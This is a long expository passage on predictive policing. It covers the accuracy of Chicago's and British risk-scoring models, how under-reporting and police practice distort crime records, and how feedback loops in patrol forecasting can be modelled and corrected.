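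Of the 500 people on the list, 83 were shot, a remarkably high share for such a rare event. The other 417 were not shot, and the 83 made up only 2% of the city's 4,244 shooting victims. Extending the list to 4,244 people would include 486 victims, or 11.5%. A third of all victims had too little recent contact with the police to get a score.

It is unclear whether victims are easier to predict than shooters, because police records of victims are more complete. Nearly everyone with a gunshot wound goes to hospital, and Illinois law requires hospitals to report firearm injuries to the police. But in Chicago in the early 2010s, fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings and fewer than half of homicides led to an arrest. A model that predicts shooters has to be trained on these arrests, so its predictions partly reflect whom the police catch.

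Police records can make a worse model look better because they count only the shooters who are arrested. Suppose one model picks 100 men who all go on to shoot someone, and the police arrest 10 of them. The records show 10 correct predictions and 90 false alarms. Another model picks 100 men whom the police watch closely. Only 30 of them shoot someone, but the police arrest half of those, so the records show 15 correct predictions and the second model looks more accurate.

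In *A Rule-Based Model for Victim Prediction*, Ozer, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) built a scoring system from criminological theory. It identified 32.2% of future shooting suspects but only 25.8% of future victims, which seems to contradict the idea that victims are easier to predict. A list drawn up for a violence prevention programme included fewer of both, with 9.4% of the suspects and 13% of the victims. However, a suspect is someone the police have identified, so we can't tell from these figures whether shooters are easier to predict.

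### What arrest records add and distort

To test how much each kind of information helped, Heller and colleagues retrained the model without it. They also tried simpler methods. The table shows how many of the 4,244 people with the highest scores were actual victims.

| Model | Victims found |
|---|---|
| Full model | 486 |
| Without the person's own arrests | 432 |
| Without own arrests or information on associates | 383 |
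| Same method with the ten best predictors | 464 |
| Linear regression with all predictors | 443 |
| Linear regression with the ten best predictors | 419 |

Arrest records improve the model's predictions, since it found 54 fewer victims without them. Leaving out only the information on associates made little difference, because a person's own record contains mostly the same information. This helps explain why Chicago's first list, which used only links to associates, did so badly. A linear regression with ten predictors found 86% as many victims as the full model, and a city could explain that formula to the people it scores.

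Arrests, like the crimes officers discover themselves, depend partly on where officers are, so a man on a heavily patrolled street will probably be arrested more often than one who behaves the same way elsewhere. Nothing in the data corrects for this when a model predicts arrests, but a model that predicts gunshot wounds can correct for it. If arrests are a weaker sign of danger in some group, a smaller share of its members with long records will be shot, and the model can learn to give their arrests less weight.

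The model's predictions seem to have been accurate on average. Black residents appeared in the data four times as often as white residents, and their average predicted risk was more than twice that of other groups, but that prediction matched the rate at which they were shot. The model somewhat overestimated the risk for Hispanic men with high scores. Even with accurate averages, it could rank people within a group incorrectly, because it can't detect when one man has more arrests than another only because of where he lives.

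Arrest records also determine which victims the model can find. Victims among the top 4,244 averaged 2.1 arrests in the previous year, compared with 0.2 for the victims it missed. The top 4,244 included almost no women. Heller and colleagues suggest that shootings by partners may be harder to predict from police data, but they could not tell from their records which shootings were by partners.

### A coding error in the West Midlands

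Eight British police forces and the National Crime Agency set up the National Data Analytics Solution, a shared project to build predictive tools. In a 2019 briefing to the ethics committee of West Midlands Police, the project proposed a tool to predict who would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife. The tool would give a risk score to everyone known to the police.

According to the original claim, 54 of every 100 people whom the model rated as high risk in the West Midlands, and 74 of every 100 in West Yorkshire, would go on to commit such an offence. In July 2020 the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) told the committee that it had found a flaw in the code and that the true precision was "significantly lower".

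The low base rate should have made people suspicious of a 54% precision. Of about 400,000 people in the police data, 1.9% would commit most serious violence of any kind. A first offence with a gun or knife is rarer still, so 54% would have been more than 28 times the precision of picking people at random.

After fixing the code, the team made the task easier by dropping the conditions that the offence be the person's first and involve a weapon. The tool now predicted any most serious violence within two years. Precision rose substantially but was still below the figures first claimed. The change also undermined the tool's purpose, because many of the highest-scoring people were already well known to the police, who had often tried to intervene.

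The team then proposed using the scores to narrow down lists that forces had already made. It tested this on old data by recreating a monthly list of 65 people for a knife crime programme called Guardian. Within two years, 24 of the 65 (37%) had committed "most serious violence". The model rated 29 people as elevated risk, and 13 of them (45%) committed such violence, compared with 11 of the other 36 (31%). With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. Police who dealt only with the 29 would have missed nearly half of the future offenders on the list.

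The team told the committee that the model was not ready for use. The committee had also asked the team to present results in the same way as the calculation about the million people, giving how many people a model would flag, how many of those it would flag wrongly, and how many it would miss. This would not have caught the coding error, but it would show officers what a precision figure means in practice, even when the figure is correct.

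### The British "murder prediction" project

The largest recent attempt, the UK Ministry of Justice's Homicide Prediction Project, became public in April 2025 when the civil liberties group Statewatch published *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*. Statewatch had obtained documents about the project through freedom of information requests. The documents showed that Greater Manchester Police had agreed to share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The data included markers for mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, which the ministry expected to have "significant predictive power". The documents also referred to the project's "future operationalisation".

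The ministry published the results in December 2025 as *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied 274,811 people who had at least one conviction and a completed risk assessment by the start of 2015. They tried to predict which of them would be convicted in the next nine years of serious non-sexual violence, a broader category than homicide. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year, but more than 4,600 convictions a year for homicide or similarly grave violence.

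Even over nine years and with a broader outcome, only 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women were convicted of such an offence. Among people held out of the training data, 18% of the men and 4.5% of the women the model flagged were later convicted. The other published figures imply that it flagged about 4% of the men, including roughly a fifth of the men who were later convicted.

The 18% comes from a much easier task than Chicago's 16.6%. It is four times the base rate for the men in the study and covers nine years, while the Chicago figure is 19 times the rate for everyone scored there and covers 18 months. The ministry's model correctly classified 93.5% of the men, but a program that cleared all of them would have correctly classified 95.5%.

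The sensitive data contributed little. No health variable was among the 100 best predictors for men, although the health information was patchy and much of it came from what people told probation staff. Adding records from Greater Manchester and West Midlands Police did not improve the predictions either, but those records covered only about 8% of the people in the study, so the test may have understated their value. Criminal history, age and violence in prison were strong predictors. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later.

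The ministry says that this was research, not an operational tool, and there is no sign that it had put a homicide predictor into use by late 2026. Statewatch's concern about future use was still reasonable. Setchi and colleagues recommend adding prison behaviour to the scores that probation staff already use, and they encourage police forces to build their own predictors, subject to legal and ethical safeguards. West Midlands Police was already testing two new predictors, though neither was in operation when the study came out. Probation staff routinely use statistical scores, and *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance v3.3*, which the prison and probation service (HMPPS) issued in March 2026, tells them to use the scores alongside their own judgement. As Statewatch points out, the ministry's own research has found such scores less accurate for Black offenders than for white offenders.

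### Offering help or watching people

The best argument for scoring people is that shootings do great harm, and much of it falls on a few people. Heller and colleagues put the social cost of a gunshot injury at $2.3 million. The 83 shootings among their top 500 people therefore cost about $191 million, and a programme that halved the risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person. By the same calculation, a programme that cost $20,000 per person would pay for itself with anyone whose risk was above about 1.7%. Both figures depend on the programme halving the risk, and there is little evidence that any programme can do this for people in so much danger.

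Good rankings would also help researchers find out what reduces shootings. A trial would need 680 people to detect a halving of shootings if it recruited from the riskiest 1% of those scored, but 1,092 if it recruited from the next 1%.

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. Acting on a risk of 16.6% makes sense under the cutoff rule for unequal errors if missing a future victim is at least five times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to accept if the action is an offer of counselling or a job. The 417 people wrongly flagged can refuse the offer or may benefit from it anyway, and the main harm is that someone else misses out on a place.

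If police respond with surveillance, the 417 people may face repeated stops, searches and home visits that they can't refuse. The benefit is also doubtful, because the score measures the risk of being shot rather than the risk of shooting someone. Some of these people may also be dangerous to others, but Heller and colleagues could not say how many because they had no reliable record of who shoots people. They add that a score alone may not meet the legal standard for stopping or arresting someone in the United States, especially since police could raise a person's score by arresting them more often.

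Some criminologists argue that low precision can be worth accepting when scoring offenders, because failing to stop a killer is far worse than troubling an innocent person. For the imaginary list of 10,089 people, a missed killer would have to count as at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm, assuming police can prevent a killing once they have the name. Chicago police had the names, but this made no measurable difference to who was shot.

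Another objection is that people can get a high score without having been convicted of anything. On Chicago's first list, a man's score could rise because someone he had once been arrested with was murdered. Setchi and colleagues call using such information a dilemma, because acting on a series of incidents that never led to a charge might prevent a killing in one case and be unfair in another. Limiting scores to people with convictions would reduce the unfairness but would leave out everyone whose first conviction is for a killing.

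Not using scores doesn't remove error or bias either, because somebody still has to choose who gets help. Outreach workers usually choose, and they may favour people they know or can easily reach. READI Chicago, a voluntary programme for men at high risk of gun violence, found some men through outreach workers and others through a model closely related to the one Heller and colleagues studied. The programme did not give the police information about the men the model picked. The men referred by outreach workers responded better overall, but the fall in serious violence among them came entirely from those the model had also rated as high risk.

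## How far does recorded crime differ from crime committed?

A forecast can match police records well and still be wrong about where crime happens, because most crime never enters those records. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that Americans suffered 6.7 million violent crimes and 13.1 million property crimes in 2024. The figures come from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which covers crimes people have experienced, whether or not they told the police. The police heard about 48% of the violent crimes and 30% of the property crimes, or a little over a third of the total.

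Forecasts go wrong when the share of crime that gets reported differs from place to place. If every neighbourhood reported the same share, ranking cells by recorded crime would give much the same order as ranking them by crime committed, apart from the extra noise from smaller counts.

### From the offence to the forecast

Before the police can record a crime, someone has to notice it. A man whose pocket has been picked may think he dropped his wallet, and then neither the police nor a survey will count the theft. Next, a victim or witness has to call the police. Tapp and Coen list common reasons for not calling, including fear of reprisal, not wanting to get the offender into trouble, and a belief that the police could not or would not help.

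The police then decide whether to record a reported crime. In 2014 inspectors estimated that forces in England and Wales failed to record 19% of reported crimes. Recording has improved since. According to UnHerd (2026), forces correctly recorded 88.3% of reported rapes in 2014 and 93% in audits between 2021 and 2025. That change would raise recorded rapes by about 5% even if the number committed stayed the same.

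An officer also has to choose a category, and somebody has to enter a usable time and place. In *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) had to drop 11% of 2.1 million crime records from Mexico City because the place or time was missing or the offence label didn't fit their categories. Finally, people outside the police see only what a department releases. Chicago's public data, for example, give the block where a crime happened but not the address, so a crime near the edge of a cell can end up in the wrong one.

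Crimes are lost from the data at each stage, and the losses compound. If victims report 48% of violent crimes, police record 93% of the reports, and software can map 79% of the records, as it could in Seattle, only 35% of the crimes reach the forecast. This result is only an illustration, because the three figures come from different places and offences.

### What American victims report

The table shows how much of each type of crime the police heard about. The first two columns of figures are from Tapp and Coen. The others are from *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023* (Wang and Thompson, 2025), which pools four years of the same survey and groups victims by where they live.

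| Crime | 2023 | 2024 | City, 2020–23 | Suburb, 2020–23 | Countryside, 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle theft | 72% | 75% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% | 63% | 49% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% | 42% | 43% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% | 32% | 39% | 46% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% | 13% | 29% | 52% |
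| Other theft | 25% | 25% | 20% | 28% | 31% |
| All violent crime | 45% | 48% | 38% | 43% | 51% |

The National Crime Victimization Survey's robbery and rape figures probably overstate how much victims' behaviour changed between 2023 and 2024. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, gave half of the 2024 sample a new questionnaire, so that year's figures are based on only half the usual number of people. The share of serious violence reported to the police rose from about half to over 60%, and Asher, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason.

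In the pooled figures, which are steadier, people in cities reported 38% of violent crimes, compared with 51% in the countryside. City residents reported a smaller share of simple assaults than suburban residents but a larger share of robberies. Using a single reporting rate for each area to correct recorded crime would therefore adjust the figures for some offences in the wrong direction.

Reporting also varies widely with the victim's age. In 2024 the police learned of 22% of violent crimes against people aged 12 to 17 and 58% of those against people aged 65 or over. Differences by race were smaller. The figure was 48% for both white and Hispanic victims, 51% for Black victims, and 40% for Asian and Pacific Islander victims. These national averages don't support the assumption that Black Americans report less crime because they trust the police less, though they could hide low reporting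 in particular neighbourhoods.

The survey can't answer that question for any one city. Its 2024 figures come from 109,341 people nationwide. If the sample were spread evenly, a city with a million residents aged 12 or over would supply about 380 of them, and only five or six of those would have been victims of violence that year. That is too few people to estimate a reporting rate for each police district, let alone for each cell.

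### How far to trust the surveys

Surveys also miss crimes. For 2024, the new questionnaire counted 911,000 rapes and sexual assaults, while the old one counted 561,000. If victims reported none of the additional 350,000 to the police, the reporting rate would fall from 24% to about 15%. The robbery figures were nearly the same on both questionnaires. *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026) found that the gap was generally larger for crimes that victims often keep from the police. Under-reporting may therefore be worse than the table suggests.

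Many people also decline to take part. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, report that 53% of eligible households responded, as did 78% of eligible people in those households, so about 41% of the intended respondents took part. If people who avoid interviewers also avoid the police, the survey will overstate how much crime gets reported. The preliminary results for 2025 don't include reporting rates.

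However, police records and the survey often agree about national crime. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) compares FBI figures for serious violence with the survey's estimate of what victims reported to the police. The two were close in most years from 2000 to 2019, but have diverged somewhat since. Both also show a large fall in crime in 2025. Police records can evidently follow a national trend while missing half of the crimes. A place-based forecast needs more than an accurate national trend, because it depends on differences between one street and another.

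### England and Wales

The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews people aged 16 and over in their homes about the previous 12 months. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used it to estimate that there were 9.7 million incidents of "headline crime" in the year to June 2026. This total excludes domestic abuse, sexual assault, stalking and harassment, which the survey measures separately. The ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) labels the survey figures "accredited official statistics" and gives police recorded crime the lesser label "official statistics".

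Reporting is very low for some offences. In the survey for the year to March 2020, fewer than one in six women who had experienced rape or assault by penetration since the age of 16 had told the police. In the early 2020s, fewer than one in seven frauds were reported to the police or Action Fraud, the national reporting centre at the time.

A household survey covers few crimes against businesses, for which police records may be the main source. Police recorded 507,086 shoplifting offences in the year to March 2026, down 4%, according to Asian Trader's *Shoplifting falls 4% but retailers warn crime remains 'far too serious'*. The ONS thought earlier rises probably reflected both more theft and better reporting, since police had been urging shops to report every incident. A forecasting model using these records would treat better reporting as more shoplifting.

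### Why some crimes leave better records

A homicide usually leaves a body, so relatives, doctors or a coroner will alert the police. Victim surveys can't count homicides, but death certificates provide a count that doesn't depend on police files. Some killings are still not recorded as homicides, for instance when a poisoning is mistaken for a natural death or a victim remains a missing person.

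Owners of stolen cars have good reasons to call the police, because they want the car back and their insurer will normally ask for a police report before paying. Someone punched by a relative or acquaintance may see the matter as private or too minor to report. Victims of sexual offences may also fear the offender or expect the police not to believe them.

Drug use leaves the patchiest records of all, since most of them are discovered incidents and depend on whom officers search.

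A crime can therefore be well recorded and still be hard to forecast. Homicide is well recorded but too rare to forecast easily, while assault is common but often goes unreported. Car theft is both common and well recorded, which may partly explain why it was the easiest crime to forecast in the Newark study.

### Two areas with the same amount of crime

Suppose two areas each have 100 offences in a year. Victims report 80% of them in the first area and 40% in the second, so the police record 80 offences in one and 40 in the other. If the police share out patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the second area gets a third of the patrols, although it has half of the crime. It would need 200 offences to get as many patrols as the first.

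Many systems flag only the top few cells rather than sharing out patrols in proportion, so the second area could get no patrols.

Unequal reporting also distorts what a self-exciting model learns from pairs of crimes. If one burglary leads to another and victims decide independently whether to report, police learn of both burglaries in 64% of pairs in the first area (0.8 × 0.8) but only 16% in the second (0.4 × 0.4). This is a fourfold difference in recorded pairs, compared with a twofold difference in recorded crime. The model will therefore tend to miss repeat burglaries in the second area as well as underestimate its background rate.

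*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) filtered Baltimore's crime records with one fixed reporting probability for all neighbourhoods, and lists this among its limitations. Such a filter removes crimes but leaves each neighbourhood's share of the total about the same, so the simulation cannot show the effect of reporting rates that differ between neighbourhoods.

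### The test in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested the effect of unequal reporting with data from Bogotá. The city suited the test because a survey showed how many people in each district had been victims of crime and how many had reported it. It was also a realistic setting because Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos (2018), in *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling*, had already built a version of PredPol's self-exciting model for the city.

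The researchers generated synthetic crimes across the city, matching the number in each district to the survey's victimisation rate. They then deleted crimes at random until each district kept only the share that its residents said they had reported. They trained a self-exciting model on the remaining crimes and compared its predicted hot spots with the hot spots in the full synthetic data.

In one district with little reporting, the model found only about 20% of the true hot spots. In another with a lot of reporting, it predicted about 20% more hot spots than there were. Predictions shifted from areas with high crime and low reporting to areas where people reported more, including some with moderate crime.

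The Bogotá simulation's forecasts were biased even though it had no officers looking for crime. Developers often defend their systems by saying that they use only crimes reported by victims and leave out arrests and drug offences. This avoids the bias from where officers choose to look, but not the bias found in the simulation. The size of the error is less certain, because it depends on the survey rates being right and the simulation assumed that everyone in a district was equally likely to report.

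### Downgraded offences and unlawful policing

Officers can also distort the data after a victim has called. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2017), Jeffrey Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, simulated officers whose bias affects how they classify offences. Some downgrade offences, for example by recording an aggravated assault as a simple one, and others upgrade them. Downgrading removes crimes from a forecast of serious offences, much as under-reporting does, while upgrading adds less serious crimes to it.

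Upgrading even a small share of minor offences can greatly inflate the count of serious ones, because minor offences are so common. The United States has about three simple assaults for every aggravated one. Suppose two areas each have 100 aggravated and 300 simple assaults. In the first, officers downgrade 20% of the aggravated assaults, which leaves 80. In the second, they upgrade 10% of the simple assaults, which raises the aggravated count to 130. The second area now appears to have over 60% more serious violence, though the two are identical. A model that counts all assaults together would avoid this error, since both areas total 400, but it could not distinguish places with serious violence from places with minor assaults.

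The bias Brantingham considered was hypothetical. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) looked for real cases in 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing and had also faced official investigations or court-supervised settlements over unlawful or biased policing. In nine of them, it found evidence that records from the period of misconduct were, or could have been, used in the forecasts.

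Police misconduct can also distort crime records, through false arrests, planted evidence and pressure on officers to keep crime figures down. Adjusting for the share of crimes reported to police can't correct such records. The adjustment accounts for unreported crimes, but it doesn't remove a drug offence that was recorded because an officer planted the drugs.

The paper doesn't measure how much the misconduct changed any forecast, and the effect probably depends on the offence. A burglary model trained on calls from householders wouldn't use data on false drug arrests, but it would still be less accurate if officers had talked victims out of filing reports to make the figures look better.

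### The gap in America's national figures

On 1 January 2021 the FBI stopped accepting the monthly summaries that most police agencies had sent it for decades. It required a more detailed format, the National Incident-Based Reporting System, and many agencies weren't ready. Nearly 40% of all agencies, including the police in New York and Los Angeles, sent no data for that year. The FBI used estimates to fill the gap, and in 2022 it began accepting summaries again.

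Coverage has since recovered. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), 87.3% of agencies took part in 2025, serving 96.2% of the population. The missing agencies mostly serve small populations, so rural areas and small towns probably still have the worst coverage.

The gap made little difference to a city forecasting from its own files. It matters more to researchers who compare cities or pool their records, because many cities' 2021 figures are missing or estimated. The change of format can also cause false jumps in the figures. The old summaries generally counted only the most serious offence in each incident, so if a burglar beat up a homeowner, they included an aggravated assault but no burglary. The new system counts both. A model trained on data from both systems could treat the extra burglaries as a real increase.

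### Correcting for unreported crime

The simplest correction is to divide recorded crime by the reporting rate. In the example with two areas, 80 ÷ 0.8 and 40 ÷ 0.4 both give 100. The method needs an accurate rate for each area and offence. If the 40% came from interviews with 100 victims, the true rate could easily be between 30% and 50%, and the estimate would range from 80 to 133 offences. Division also leaves a cell with no recorded crimes at zero, whatever the reporting rate.

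The reporting rate can also change. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of policies in Bolivia, makes reporting depend partly on trust in institutions, so a reform that increases trust can raise recorded crime even if no more people become victims. A city that kept using the old, lower reporting rate to estimate how much crime was committed would overestimate it.

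Since few cities have local rates, Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, tried to infer them. Their model assumes that

z = y × π

where z is the number of recorded crimes in a census tract on a given day, y is the true number and π is the tract's reporting rate. One part of a neural network estimates y from past recorded crimes and phone data on people's movements. Another part estimates π from census data. For property crime it uses poverty and unemployment. For violent crime it uses poverty and six other measures, such as the shares of residents who were born abroad or can't speak English. The researchers train the two parts together so that their product matches recorded crime, then use only y to forecast the next day.

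They tested the model on Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis in the last five months of 2020. They used several measures of how differently the forecasts treated areas with white and minority residents. The gap was smaller than with an uncorrected model in 69% of comparisons for property crime and 85% for violent crime. Accuracy generally fell. The F1 score for property crime fell from 0.543 to 0.444 in Minneapolis but stayed at 0.362 in Chicago. Chicago's score for violent crime fell from 0.286 to 0.215.

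Wu and Frias-Martinez could check the forecasts only against recorded crime, so a model that correctly flagged a tract with many unreported crimes would lose points. The test therefore doesn't show whether the correction worked, despite the lower scores.

Police records show only the product of the number of crimes (y) and the share reported (π). A tract with 40 recorded crimes could have had 100 crimes with 40% reported, or 50 with 80% reported. The model can distinguish these cases only by assuming that the census measures affect reporting and have no separate effect on crime, which is implausible for poverty and unemployment. Even the link between income and reporting is unstable. In the American survey, the police heard about 39% of violent crimes against people in households earning under $25,000 in 2023, and 54% in the next income band. In 2024 the figures were 56% and 43%.

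The forecasts also changed in a puzzling direction. If poor and minority areas report less of their crime, a correction should add predicted crime there, yet the corrected model put fewer minority residents in predicted hot spots. It may have treated some real differences in crime as differences in reporting. Whatever the reason, a smaller gap between groups doesn't show that the model recovered the missing crimes.

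Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues make a more modest attempt in their November 2026 study of Mexico City. They divided the city into hexagonal cells and described each by the pattern of its crime records, including the hours and days when crimes happened, the mix of offences and the delay before people reported them. A neural network used these patterns to find the 32 most similar cells for each cell, often on the other side of the city. The researchers measured how much each cell's pattern differed from its peers' and flagged the most unusual 5%, or 53 of the 1,058 cells. When they changed the number of peers, 45 of the 53 were still flagged every time.

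The method assumes that people should report crime in similar ways in cells with similar records, and that an unusual pattern may point to a reporting problem. It can't detect a problem that all the similar cells share. It would also miss uniform under-reporting, because if residents reported only 40% of every type of crime at every hour, the total would fall but the pattern would stay the same. The researchers also compare totals, but they leave that comparison out of the score.

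Small numbers may explain some of the flags. The five most unusual cells had only 32 to 45 records each over about nine years, compared with the 52 to 80 expected based on their peers. With 33 records, a cell averages between one and two for each hour of the day, so its daily pattern would probably look odd by chance. The researchers removed cells with fewer than 30 records to limit this problem, but the removed cells could include the places where people report least. They describe the flags as a list of areas to investigate, and say that only outside evidence, such as a victim survey, could show whether crime there goes unreported.

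## Can predictions reinforce themselves?

Unequal reporting can make a forecast wrong even if nobody acts on it. When police do act on it, the forecast also affects where officers go, and therefore which offences they see and record. If those records go into the next forecast, an early error can persist or grow in what researchers call a feedback loop.

Suppose people use drugs equally often on Ash Street and Birch Street. Last year police recorded 12 drug offences on Ash Street and 10 on Birch Street, only because a patrol route passed along Ash Street. The software ranks Ash Street higher, so a commander sends this week's patrol there. The officers find three people with drugs. Nobody patrols Birch Street, so police record nothing there. The totals are now 15 and 10, and Ash Street gets the patrol again next week. The records seem to confirm the forecast, although drug use on the two streets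 is still the same.

Predictions can reinforce themselves only if forecasts steer patrols, patrols add records that police would not otherwise have, and those records go into later forecasts. For burglary, patrols usually add few such records, because victims call the police wherever officers happen to be. Seismologists, whose mathematics PredPol borrowed, don't have this feedback problem because they have "seismographs everywhere". *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats this contrast in its account of predictive policing.

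### Drug arrests in Oakland

The best-known demonstration uses drug crime in Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records with an estimate of actual drug use that didn't come from the police. They created a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents with the same make-up as the city's, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each grid square used illegal drugs.

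Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland and varied mainly with how many people lived in each square. But drug arrests in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two mostly non-white, low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Estimated drug use was about the same in every racial group, but police who followed these forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Low-income households would also have received more than their share of patrols.

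This part of the study involved no feedback, so the inequality in the forecasts came from inequality already in the arrest records. To study a feedback loop, the researchers assumed that officers sent to a flagged square would record 20% more drug crime there. When they included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts, the algorithm predicted a growing share of crime in the flagged squares.

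The 20% is a guess about how officers behave. Because it caps the simulated extra crimes at a fifth of those that police actually recorded, this kind of loop can keep the same squares at the top of the ranking but can't grow without limit.

The estimate of drug use also has weaknesses. It applies a national survey to one city. Lum acknowledges in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the human rights research group HRDAG, that the comparison also assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. If police make many of their drug arrests where dealers gather, arrests would be more concentrated than drug users' homes even without bias. That could explain part of the 200-fold difference, though probably not all of it.

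### Two areas and one officer

Ensign and colleagues used a simpler model to work out where a feedback loop leads. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and visits one of them each day. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the area of that colour, so an area with 60% of the records gets about 60% of the visits. If the officer discovers a crime during a visit, the officer adds another ball of that area's colour to the urn.

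Suppose a visit is equally likely to turn up a crime in either area, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. On average, the share of red balls stays at 60%, because A gets 60% of the visits and so supplies 60% of the new records. The loop preserves the bias in the old records without adding to it. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the final share of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An officer who chose the area by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that visits to both areas were equally likely to turn up a crime.

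The result is more extreme if the crime rates differ, even slightly. Suppose a visit has a 10% chance of turning up a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. When the officer divides the visits evenly, B supplies 52.4% of the new records, so its share of the visits rises. At 60% of the visits, B supplies 62.3% of the new records, and at 90% it supplies 90.8%. B's share of visits keeps growing because its share of new records is always a little higher. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every visit, although its fair share is only 52.4%.

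If each area starts with 100 records, B would need roughly 8,600 records before it got 60% of the visits. At one visit a day, that would take more than 300 years.

The feedback loop runs faster if the areas' crime rates differ more or if old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated both, using the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents. They estimated that these areas had 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball, which represents a past record, had a 1% chance of being removed each day, because real systems also discard old crimes. In simulations of 1,000 days, the officer ended up going only to the area with the higher rate.

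### Adding calls from the public

Most police data also include incidents that residents report, and these arrive whether or not an officer is there. Ensign and colleagues therefore let both areas add reported incidents to the urn every day. We can derive the final split from four quantities:

- a and b are the crime rates in areas A and B.
- x is the share of visits that go to A.
- w is the weight of discovered incidents in the data, so 1 − w is the weight of reported ones.

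On an average day, A gains wax + (1 − w)a in weighted records and B gains wb(1 − x) + (1 − w)b. The split stops changing when A's share of the new records equals its share of the visits:

x = [wax + (1 − w)a] / [wax + wb(1 − x) + (1 − w)(a + b)]

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

w(a − b)x² + [(1 − w)(a + b) − w(a − b)]x − (1 − w)a = 0

If both kinds of incident have equal weight, w is 0.5 and the equation simplifies to (a − b)x² + 2bx − a = 0. With the Oakland rates, this is 0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0, which gives x = 0.599. The area with more crime gets about 60% of the visits. Its fair share is 3.69 ÷ (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%, so the loop still distorts the patrols, but only by about three percentage points.

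The table gives the final share of visits to the area with more crime, for different weights.

| Weight of discovered incidents | Oakland rates (3.69 and 2.82) | Rates of 11% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the fair share) | 56.7% | 52.4% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| 0.9 | 77.6% | 62.4% |
| 0.99 | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

As Ensign and colleagues emphasise, reported incidents weaken the loop but can't remove it. One area takes almost all of the visits only when nearly all of the weight is on discovered incidents. When discovered and reported incidents have equal weight, an area's share of visits is never off by more than about seven percentage points. The error is largest when one area has about three times as much crime as the other. The quieter area then gets 18% of the visits instead of 25%, so its residents would lose more than a quarter of their fair share of patrols.

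For most offences other than drug possession, crimes that officers discover themselves are a small part of the data. According to figures cited by Wu and Frias-Martinez, victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and officers on the scene report about 6%. If discoveries made up 6% of the records in the Oakland example, the area with more crime would get about 57% of the visits, almost exactly its fair share.

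### Discarding records to break the loop

Ensign and colleagues also propose a fix. When an officer discovers a crime in A, the software keeps the record with a probability equal to B's share of the visits. For a discovery in B, it uses A's share. The software therefore discards a larger share of the discoveries from the area that officers visit more often.

Suppose an officer makes 900 visits to A, where the chance of discovering a crime is 10%, and 100 visits to B, where it is 11%. The officer discovers 90 crimes in A and 11 in B, so A has about eight times as many recorded crimes. The software then keeps 10% of A's records, which is 9, and 90% of B's, which is 9.9 on average. The ratio of A's records to B's is now 10 to 11, which matches the true rates.

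This filter discards about 82 of the 101 records. We can instead keep them all and divide each area's count by its share of the visits, which gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for A and 11 ÷ 0.1 = 110 for B. Survey statisticians make the same adjustment when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. Reported incidents don't need to be filtered, because they don't depend on where the officer went.

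The repair filters only the records that go into the forecasting software, so a department could apply it without changing the software itself. Ensign and colleagues tested it by running PredPol's algorithm on Oakland data for a simulated year, 300 times. Without the filter, the split of patrols between two areas varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the correct figure. PredPol still seemed prone to the loop even when the data included many reported incidents. With the filter, the split fluctuated noisily around the correct figure.

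The repair depends on the generous assumption that discovered and reported incidents both follow the true crime rate. The filter doesn't correct for officers searching people more readily in A, which produces more records per visit for the same amount of crime, or for residents of B reporting less of their crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the repair might fail in such cases.

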